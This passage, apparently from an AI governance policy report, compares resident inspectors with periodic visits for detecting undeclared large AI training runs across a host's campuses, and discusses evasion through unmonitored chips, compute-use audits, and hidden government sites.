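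An inspectorate should put instruments and occasional visits at every declared site before adding residents at a few. Suppose a host has ten campuses like the example site, and the inspectorate can afford either one resident post or 90 visits a year. If it chooses the resident post, the host can train at any of the other nine campuses. With nine visits a year to each campus and records that the host can't alter, inspectors would discover a training run at any of them after about 41 days on average. Without reliable records, the same visits would catch about half of 10^27 FLOP runs and less than 1 percent of 10^25 FLOP runs.

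A host could also move the work to unmonitored chips inside an inspected company. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, argues that this is a way around almost any restriction on the inputs to AI research. Lifland proposes company reports on computing use, similar to Dean and Larsen's, that outside auditors would check. An auditor who had to account for all of a company's chips might notice that some were missing from the monitored halls, but a resident team at one campus could not.

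Neither the auditor nor the resident inspectors would find a secret government site with undeclared chips. To find such sites, AI Frontiers relies on chip makers' records, satellite images and electricity use. These could expose a large campus but might miss a one-megawatt site, which is large enough to break a limit of 10^24. With a limit that low, the inspectorate may detect more by adding a few investigators at chip factories and repair workshops than by adding another resident team at a campus it already watches.
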